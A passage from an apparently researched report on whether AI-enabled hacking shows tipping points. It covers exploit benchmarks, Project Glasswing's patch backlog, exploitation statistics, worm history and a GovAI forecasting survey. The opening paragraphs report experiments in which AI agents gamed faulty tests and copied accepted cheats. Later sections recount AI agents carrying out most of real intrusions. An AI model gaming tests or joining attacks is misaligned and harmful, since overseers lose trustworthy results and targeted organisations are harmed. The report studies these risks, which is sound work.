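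The experiments that changed only what an agent saw are better evidence that cheating is contagious. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the networks, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Cheating could therefore spread much less easily in a mixed population of agents than among 256 copies of the same model.

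Agents also carried the habit of cheating over to new problems. When the next problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Clearing an agent's memory between tasks may therefore remove most of the effect.

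Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After reading the same warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled a cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

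## What attackers and defenders experienced in 2025 and 2026

Records of the flaws that people have found, fixed and exploited give some idea of whether AI has already changed what happens on real networks, which laboratory results can't show. But the records are patchy, and many come from companies that sell protection against attacks.

If there was a tipping point, those records should show some measure of harm, such as the number of flaws that attackers exploit each month, breaking away from its earlier trend. The measure would also keep climbing for a while after the original cause had stopped changing, because losses had weakened defenders or funded more attacks. A sharp rise without this feedback may still be a threshold effect. In either case, the people keeping the records would have to be counting the same things as before, because a rise that comes from a new way of counting is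 not evidence of a change in attacks.

### A leap in writing exploits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations, about 50 by May, so that they could secure their software before others had similar models. This programme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic was concerned about the model's skill at finding *vulnerabilities*, flaws an attacker might use, and writing *exploits*, code that uses those flaws.

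Exploit writing changed the most. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report testing whether models could turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

In another test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects through roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash at each on a scale from 1 to 5.

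| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Mild crash (levels 1 and 2) | about 250–275 | 595 |
| More serious crash (levels 3 and 4) | 1 | a handful |
| Complete control of the program (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

Mild crashes slightly more than doubled, while complete takeovers rose from zero to ten. This pattern is expected because a takeover requires many more steps than a mild crash, and the chances of success at each step multiply. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

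Capability itself also jumped a little. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, but Epoch AI points out that several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

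The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The gains were larger on attacks that take many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model scored 0 out of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, though, and a model with a 15% chance of success per attempt would score zero about one time in five. Quinn reported on the website Digit that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

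The blogger foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, says the model shows "a dangerous threshold effect". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, doesn't think it broke the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but agrees that hacking ability had crossed a threshold. The test results support the claim of a threshold for exploit writing. Whether anything crossed a threshold outside the tests depends on what attackers and defenders did next.

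### More flaws than people can fix

Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Volunteers maintain many of these, and they have to fix whatever Anthropic reports. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the state of Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

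| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports and released about 23 patches a week, so the backlog grew steadily until it had tripled. The share of reports with a known patch still rose from 6% to 12%.

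Anthropic had expected many more patches once maintainers had the customary 90 days to fix the flaws. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, fewer than 40% of those flaws would have a patch after more than five months. The true share could be higher, because maintainers often release fixes without announcing them and Anthropic may have missed some. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw is less informative than it looks, because in May it could cover only the 75 of 530 reported serious flaws that had already been fixed.

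Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product, using a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Human review also delayed the candidates before they reached maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the remaining 28,000 or so. Faster review would only have moved the backlog to the maintainers.

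Part of the rise in published software flaws is due to more money for searches rather than a jump in AI's ability to find them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, apparently because earlier tools had already found nearly everything else. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better the model is at finding flaws, and that its main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

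### Disputes about the count

The security company VulnCheck reads the figures much less favourably. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442, or about 0.5%, of the 93,450 flaws that received a CVE number, the standard public identifier, between January and early November. It also counts only 217 fixes, based on a detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. The dashboard shows 629 for the same date, so the two figures must measure different things. The German website KIberblick compared both sets of numbers in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that part of VulnCheck's criticism holds and part misreads Anthropic's data. It also notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products silently.

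Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 on September 8 to 1,670 on November 2, but this jump probably means little. VulnCheck says that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so most of the increase may have come from one round of relabelling. VulnCheck also blames Anthropic for holding findings so long that other people fix the flaws first, and in September it counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

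Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy" about data in which so few flaws had patches, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has since published more details, but outsiders still can't check most of the findings.

AI-written vulnerability reports have improved a great deal. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports. On one academic test, models went from finding under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The new service sends reports without human review to projects that opt in. According to VulnCheck, curl had rejected 19 of its first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and still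 had nine to assess.

That is 6 out of 25, whereas the outside firms had judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Human review probably explains little of the difference, because the 94% covers findings the firms had not yet filtered. The firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer won't fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Curl has also been checked so much that few real flaws are left to report. Even so, each report of a harmless flaw takes up a maintainer's time.

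### Reviewers under strain

The clearest case of overload began before Mythos. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to new CVEs. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. The analysts handled nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but a backlog had been growing since early 2024. On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every submission and began concentrating on the most important ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there". NIST also moved nearly all of the old backlog into a "Not Scheduled" category.

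Submissions in early 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before, which was only slightly faster growth than the long-run rate. Steady growth was therefore enough to overload the database, and the abrupt change was in NIST's policy. Volume rose more sharply later, and by November people were publishing about 300 CVEs a day, roughly 2.6 times as many as NIST's analysts had handled per day in their best year.

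Reviewers can face the same strain when nobody is attacking them. arXiv, where researchers post preprints, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026. It described the limit as a stopgap response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported that they rose again in October, to 42,152. October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and one month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap is slowing growth. The cap directly restricts only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers in a month.

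*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This counts against the idea that quality must collapse as soon as reviewers have twice as much to check. But an unchanged share of twice as many changes still means twice as many reversals, and the share doesn't include mistakes that nobody has noticed.

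### What attackers exploited

If defenders are falling behind, attackers should be making more use of the flaws. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck tracks flaws with evidence of real attacks. The figures below come from his two 2026 reports, *State of Exploitation 2026* and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws newly known to be exploited | – | 884 | 495 |
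| Share exploited by the day of publication | 23.6% | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to exploitation | – | 120 days | 80 days |
| Exploited within 31 days of publication, per half-year | 196 | 194 | about 200 |

The second and third rows suggest opposite conclusions about attackers' speed. Attackers exploited fewer flaws before or on the day of publication, but the median delay fell by a third. The surge in new CVEs could explain some of that fall, because when more of the available flaws are recent, more of the exploited ones will be too, even if attackers work no faster.

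The last row avoids this problem and is flat. Publications rose 45% from one half-year to the next, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers so far seem to have as many flaws as they can use. Exploitation is also often discovered months or years late, so the 2026 figures will grow.

Rapid7 (2026), a report from another security company, says that the number of serious flaws under attack rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, and that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. VulnCheck's figure is 80 days, but its list is far longer and includes many obscure products, which probably accounts for most of the gap. Both companies sell products that help customers decide what to patch.

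Changes in record-keeping can also look like a tipping point here. The number of recorded exploited flaws rose significantly from 2024, but Garrity links the rise to companies that began assigning CVE numbers to WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale. The count might have missed earlier attacks on these plugins.

In tests, AI has already cut the time it takes to attack a published flaw. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then attack everyone who hasn't installed it (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn newly published flaws in Firefox and Windows into exploits in hours instead of weeks. Many defenders are much slower. Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, says that organisations fully fix only 26%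 of the flaws on the US government's list and had nearly 50% more of them to patch in 2025. US guidance now calls for patching some flaws within three days.

Flaws that people find with AI and report to maintainers don't seem unusually dangerous. Of 1,061 that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. By November they had exploited two of the 442 credited to Anthropic. These low rates are good news about defenders' use of AI, but they leave out flaws that criminals find with it. A criminal keeps such a flaw quiet, and if it later turns up in an attack, the record won't show that AI found it. The 1.3% is therefore almost no evidence about attackers' use of AI.

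### Intrusions that AI carried out

AI companies can sometimes see attacks directly because the attackers use their products. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The model also made up login details and presented public information as secret.

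In July 2025, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that used an open-weight model to generate its commands. According to foxphilip, the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI-assisted attacks as largely hypothetical, but the 2026 edition discussed real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by states.

These cases show that AI can do most of the work in a real intrusion. They fit a gradual change better than a sudden one, since people still chose the targets and made the key decisions. But they can't show a trend, because a developer sees only what happens on its own service and misses attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Developers also publish only some of what they see, so an increase in reports may reflect more investigators rather than more attacks.

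### Gains for defenders

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it fixed in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading AI models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with a stronger model, Mythos 5, but gave them only the results, not the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security.

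Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage in the long run, but warn that the transition "may be tumultuous". They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. Fuzzers worried people at first because attackers could use them too, but they are now a routine part of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also supports the expectation of a long-run defensive advantage, provided that somebody fixes the flaws.

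Mathematical proofs can replace some human code review, because one proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs. A computer can check the proofs, so people don't have to review them line by line. Such work used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. The new proofs cover only narrow properties under stated conditions, such as the absence of memory errors in single-threaded test programs for inputs up to a certain size, so they don't protect against threats such as stolen passwords.

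### Whether anything has tipped

No data series here meets the test for a tipping point. The vulnerability database comes closest to showing a threshold, because steady growth in submissions exceeded NIST's fixed capacity and NIST then stopped doing part of the work. But it shows no visible feedback, since unanalysed flaws don't cause people to submit more. The open-source backlog has grown steadily, and feedback would occur there only if attacks on unpatched flaws left maintainers less time to fix the others.

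The number of flaws exploited within 31 days is the best measure for detecting an abrupt effect. With about 200 per half-year, chance would rarely move the count by more than 40 between periods, so a doubling in early 2026 would have been obvious. No doubling appeared, which rules out a large, abrupt effect on this measure before July, but not since then. The data end twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when few outsiders had access to it, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months. The second half of 2026 is therefore the earliest that many attackers could have had a comparable model, and complete figures for that period won't exist until 2027.

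## What the history of worms and technology shows

The history of ordinary computer worms covers whole outbreaks, unlike the attack records from 2026. Large worms are also the closest real examples of programs with a replication rate above one.

### Four outbreaks

The Code Red worm, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, was close to an experiment on thresholds. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, describes two versions that differed only in how each copy generated its random list of internet addresses to attack. In the version that appeared on July 12, every copy generated the same list, so new copies mostly attacked machines that older ones had already tried. That version spread slowly and did little damage. The version that appeared on July 19 gave each copy its own list and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

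Both versions broke into computers in the same way. The programming change was tiny, but it probably raised R from well below one to well above it. The case therefore shows how much one detail can matter, rather than what happens when R rises from 0.99 to 1.01.

Slammer spread far faster than Code Red when it appeared in January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database software and fitted into a single 404-byte packet. A copy didn't need to wait for replies, so it could try about 4,000 addresses a second, compared with 11 for Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. If 75,000 machines were vulnerable, they made up about one internet address in 57,000, so a copy would have found one about every 14 seconds. That implies a doubling time of about ten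 seconds, close to the 8.5 seconds given in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) by the same team. Slammer carried no harmful payload, but its traffic clogged networks, causing flight cancellations and putting cash machines out of service.

In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen and published. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, which Russian hackers aimed at Ukraine, also displayed a ransom note, but nobody could recover the files. The 2017 figures below come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026).

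| | Code Red | Slammer | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outbreak | July 19, 2001 | January 25, 2003 | May 12, 2017 | June 27, 2017 |
| Patch available beforehand | 23 days | about 6 months | 59 days | 105 days |
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds | about 1.2 hours | not measured |
| Machines infected | 359,000 | at least 75,000 | about 230,000 | about 670,000 |
| Damage | $2.6 billion (unreliable) | no reliable figure | $1–4 billion | about $10 billion |
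| What ended the spread | the worm's own clock | too few targets and too little bandwidth | a kill switch | no route to unconnected networks |
| Average survival time at which R = 1 | 53 minutes | 12 seconds | 1.7 hours | unknown |

The last row follows from the doubling time. While defenders have removed hardly any copies, and the population doubles every T, each copy makes a new one about every 1.44 × T on average. If the average copy survived for less time than that, R would be below one. For Slammer, that time was about 12 seconds, and no human team could have removed copies that quickly. Many sites started blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

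In two of the four cases, the attackers' own programming ended the spread. Code Red's creators had set it to stop infecting machines on the 20th of each month. WannaCry stopped encrypting files if a certain web address existed, and a researcher registered that address about seven hours into the attack. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry might have infected 50 to 200 times as many machines without this kill switch, so the recorded damage depends partly on luck.

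WannaCry's doubling time is also less certain than it looks. If the number of infected machines doubled every 1.2 hours, it would grow only 57-fold in seven hours, so the worm must have started on about 4,000 machines or spread faster at first.

NotPetya did the most damage, although it entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software and then spread only within connected networks, not freely across the internet. In *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, Nguyen, Alain and colleagues released the two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, in a test network of 50 machines. WannaCry spread from machine to machine and reached all of them in about 14 minutes. NotPetya infected no other machines for the first 20 minutes, then spread from the original machine directly to the other 49 in about four minutes. Harm can therefore arrive abruptly without exponential growth if one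 copy can reach enough targets.

The damage estimates are unreliable, especially the older ones. The $2.6 billion estimate for Code Red comes from a consultancy, Computer Economics, and includes later strains. For SoBig, a worm from 2003, Halstead and Righetti found estimates from $500 million to $30 billion in a single congressional hearing. Even their figure for NotPetya rests mainly on one study, which added $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion in lost revenue among those companies' customers. Some of that revenue probably went to competitors.

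### Warnings that failed

All four worms exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. The warnings were unusually clear in 2017. Microsoft released its patch on March 14, and the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit on April 14. WannaCry struck four weeks later and made headlines around the world, yet NotPetya still infected many unpatched machines 46 days after that.

Many owners hadn't installed the patch. But NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to log in to others, including patched ones. A company that had updated 99% of its computers could still lose most of them, so the share of patched machines overstated how safe it was.

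In late July 2001, after heavy news coverage and predictions that the Code Red worm would return on August 1, the share of previously infected machines with the patch rose by only about 1.5% a day, reaching 32% when the worm came back. The new outbreak infected about 275,000 machines in its first day, roughly a quarter fewer than in July. The patched share rose to 64% only after it began. Moore and colleagues, who measured the response, concluded that people seem to need a global catastrophe before they respond to a known threat.

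Stopping these worms would have required patching nearly all the vulnerable machines, because R was so far above one. If copies of WannaCry survived for a day on average, its doubling time implies an R of about 14. Owners would have had to patch 93% of the machines still vulnerable to bring R below one. Patching half of them would have reduced the damage and doubled the doubling time, giving everyone else more time to react, but the outbreak would still have grown.

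There were also smaller precursors, as Christiano's argument predicts. The slow version of Code Red appeared a week before the fast one. In February 2017, researchers found an early version of WannaCry that had no means of spreading. Other malware was also infecting machines through the same exploit before WannaCry used it. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes Adylkuzz, a program that took over computers to mine cryptocurrency. According to SecurityWeek, victims noticed little more than slow machines and the loss of access to shared folders. Adylkuzz also closed the route it had used, to keep other malware out.

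These precursors fit Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano at least as well. They had most of the later worms' technology but very little of their impact, so few people had reason to pay attention.

### Why individuals stopped launching large worms

Defenders have already raised the threshold of skill needed to launch a major worm. Halstead and Righetti examined Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004, and individuals with modest skills launched at least some of these, probably eight. Only four have appeared since, two from organised groups and two from states.

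The defences improved in ways that should have lowered R. Most of the early worms spread by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that soon caught over 90% of spam. That year it also began releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly because of worms. In 2004 it made automatic updates the default for Windows XP, and the share of users with outdated systems fell from 95% to 10%. That drop was enough to bring a worm with an R of 9 just below one, provided that a patch existed before the worm did.

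Writing a worm also became much more work. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million machines in 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write. WannaCry and NotPetya probably each took at least a person-year of state-level skill, including the work on the exploit. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue alone. Halstead and Righetti argue that getting exploits of this quality is the main obstacle to creating such worms. The Shadow Brokers removed that obstacle for everyone at once when they leaked EternalBlue, and a capable AI system available to everyone might do the same.

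The list is weak evidence because it includes only worms publicly claimed to have caused more than $800 million in damage, and many of those claims look exaggerated. But Halstead and Righetti see no reason why the exaggeration should have changed over time, and the infection counts confirm that many early worms were very large.

The events of 2017 also suggest that better defences are not the whole explanation. Once EternalBlue was free to download, the hardest part was done, but no individual is known to have launched a major worm with it. Perhaps the remaining steps were too difficult, or the few months before most people patched were too short. Fewer people may also have wanted to launch one. Several early worm authors apparently wanted to show off their skill, and some went to prison. The criminals behind Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million machines from 2008, never used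 it for a major attack because they feared the consequences.

### Jumps in technical performance

AI Impacts has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, to judge how likely one is in AI. It counts an advance as a *discontinuity* if it takes some measure of performance well above the earlier trend. It measures the size of the jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. If a record usually rises by 2 a year and one invention raises it by 30, that is a jump of about 15 years.

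AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps equal to more than ten years of earlier progress as rare. AI Impacts had confirmed around five when it wrote this, and was still searching. By 2020 it had examined almost 40 trends and found ten events each equal to more than 100 years of earlier progress on some measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. It had chosen many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump, so these numbers overstate how common jumps are.

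AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument that AGI is more likely than other technologies to involve a large jump, though it considers the question open. To the argument from self-improvement, for example, it replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

This research concerns capability, so it doesn't directly test whether outcomes can jump. Chess programs overtook the best human players between 1984 and 2018, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the best program's largest rating jump in that period, in 2008, equaled only about four years of progress at the previous rate.

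The method also excludes measures that start at zero, because the first scooter ever made would otherwise count as an infinite jump in the number of scooters. That is sensible for technology, but threshold effects often look like a jump from zero. For example, the number of machines a worm infects stays near zero until R passes one.

One of AI Impacts' arguments for continuity is that new software rarely causes a jump, even though people can copy it onto millions of machines overnight, because it usually replaces a program that was only slightly worse. This argument works less well for worms. The July 19 version of Code Red was also only slightly better than its predecessor, but a slightly worse worm may hardly spread at all, whereas a slightly worse audio player is only slightly less valuable.

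### Engines and horses

*Horses*, the Andy Jones essay that contains the chess figures discussed earlier, begins with another example of steady progress with a late, steep effect. Jones writes that engines improved by 20% a decade for 200 years after 1700, and that horses "didn't notice" for the first 120 years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the US disappeared.

The direction is right, but the decline was much slower. US agricultural counts give roughly these totals for horses and mules:

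| Year | Horses and mules | Below the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26 million | – |
| 1930 | 19 million | 27% |
| 1940 | 14 million | 46% |
| 1950 | 8 million | 69% |
| 1960 | 3 million | 88% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell by nearly 60%, not 90%, and horses alone fell by a similar share. The number took about 45 years from its peak to fall by almost 90%. In England, working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, a loss of about 40% in 23 years. That is fast compared with the two centuries of engine development before it, but many owners could wait until a horse was old before replacing it with a tractor.

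Different engines replaced horses in different jobs, rather than one technology slowly catching up with them. Steam engines took over long-distance transport and factory machinery in the 19th century, but the number of horses kept rising because they were still needed to carry goods to and from the railway. In the US, it roughly tripled between 1870 and 1915. The internal combustion engine, which was small and light enough for a tractor or a van, replaced horses on farms and city streets. Nobody could have predicted when that would happen from a 20% improvement per decade in steam engines.

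The different jobs done by horses therefore reached their thresholds at different times, which spread the change over decades. Outcomes can also be misleading warning signs. The number of horses would have looked reassuring until about 1915, despite the threat from engines. Comparing the cost of ploughing a field with a horse and with a tractor would have been more informative.

### Thresholds that leave no record

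People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, so the cases can't show how often smooth progress leads to an abrupt effect. Nobody keeps a list of worms that died out after infecting a dozen machines, or of technologies that overtook their rivals without attracting much interest.

Successful warnings are just as hard to count. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that a worm could have exploited without user action, and security agencies warned of another WannaCry. No such worm appeared. Perhaps enough people installed the patch, or perhaps nobody capable of writing the worm wanted to release it. A history of major worms leaves this case out, even though the warning may have worked.

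Sometimes an actor crosses a capability threshold years before anyone sees an effect. The NSA had EternalBlue, the most difficult component of a worm like WannaCry, by 2012 at the latest. It used the exploit for espionage for at least five years, but there was no sign of it in the public record of infections until 2017.

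## Expert forecasts of when thresholds are crossed

In a study of computer worms for the research non-profit GovAI, Halstead and Righetti asked people to estimate when AI will let much less skilled hackers write exploits as powerful as EternalBlue, and how much more damage worms would then do.

### The GovAI survey

In the survey, an exploit is "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker remotely run any code with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than ten million systems. The threshold is crossed if, in a hypothetical study at the end of 2025, access to leading AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit, each working alone and full-time for three months. Respondents had to assume that the models had open weights and no safeguards.

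In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and 8 cybersecurity experts replied. In a second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts replied, so one expert's answer can move the expert median a long way. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study.

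The risk model divides attackers into five classes. For each class, Halstead and Righetti multiply the chance that its members could launch a worm that destroys data by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If p₁ to p₅ are these products, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

Multiplying this by the damage per attack, which they set at $1 billion to $150 billion for the respondents' answers, gives the expected damage. Multiplying the median answers from the second wave gives a rough picture of the yearly risk without further AI progress. (The fifth class, hobbyists, adds almost nothing.)

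| Attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone professional hackers | under 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Teams of ten, such as criminal gangs | 0.1% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| Leading states, such as the US, China and Russia | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| Any of them | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Experts put most of the risk with the leading states, while superforecasters put most of it with gangs and smaller states. Much of the difference comes from their estimates of how willing these groups would be to launch such a worm. The paper's estimate of the chance that any team of ten would launch one if it could was 4%, compared with 60% for the median expert and 90% for the median superforecaster. For comparison, two worms did at least a billion dollars of damage each between 2009 and 2025, or about one every eight years.

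In all three columns, lone hackers have almost no chance today, mainly because they can't write the exploit. If AI raised their chance of writing it to 25%, the yearly chance of an attack would rise only from 4% to 6% on Halstead and Righetti's figures, because lone hackers would still have just an 8% chance of managing the rest of the work. If AI did the rest as well, the yearly chance would rise to 25%. Halstead and Righetti think that an AI system good at elite exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on whether AI can also do the rest of the work, which isn't part of the survey's threshold.

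The risk model suggests that crossing the threshold would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. The first-wave respondents also estimated the risk directly:

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | If AI reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing $10 billion of damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
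| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti summarise this as a three- to fivefold rise in risk. They find the starting figures for total damage implausible, because past worms of this kind caused an average of only around $1 billion in damage a year. Very unlikely disasters strongly affect such averages. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total.

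### Safeguards and a four-month head start

Respondents also compared open release with two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the weights private, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits, and tries to block ways around the refusals. In the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of bug hunters get an unrestricted version four months before the developer publishes the weights.

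The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Respondents generally expected that refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and many worried that sophisticated groups would steal the weights and sell exploits as a service. Several doubted that four months was long enough for defenders, given how much software they have to protect. Some argued that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit.

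Figures in the GovAI study suggest that a four-month head start could be long enough or slightly too short for defenders to secure most machines. Software companies took an average of 52 days to fix the serious flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported in 2021. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patches for widely used software are installed within two weeks to three months of release. If defenders find a flaw on the first day, most machines would be safe from it after roughly 67 to 142 days, compared with a head start of about 120 days. Flaws found in the third month would mostly still be open when the weights came out. AI can help companies write patches faster, but it has less effect on how quickly people install them.

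Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest real-world test of such a head start. Almost seven months after it began, only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported had a known patch. This supports the doubters on software maintained by volunteers, but it is weaker evidence about the large companies in the survey's scheme, which have paid staff and can push updates to users.

### When respondents expected the threshold

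Halstead and Righetti give two sets of dates for when respondents thought AI would reach the threshold. Their summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, but their main text gives 2032 and 2030. They now think the dates look too late, because respondents answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

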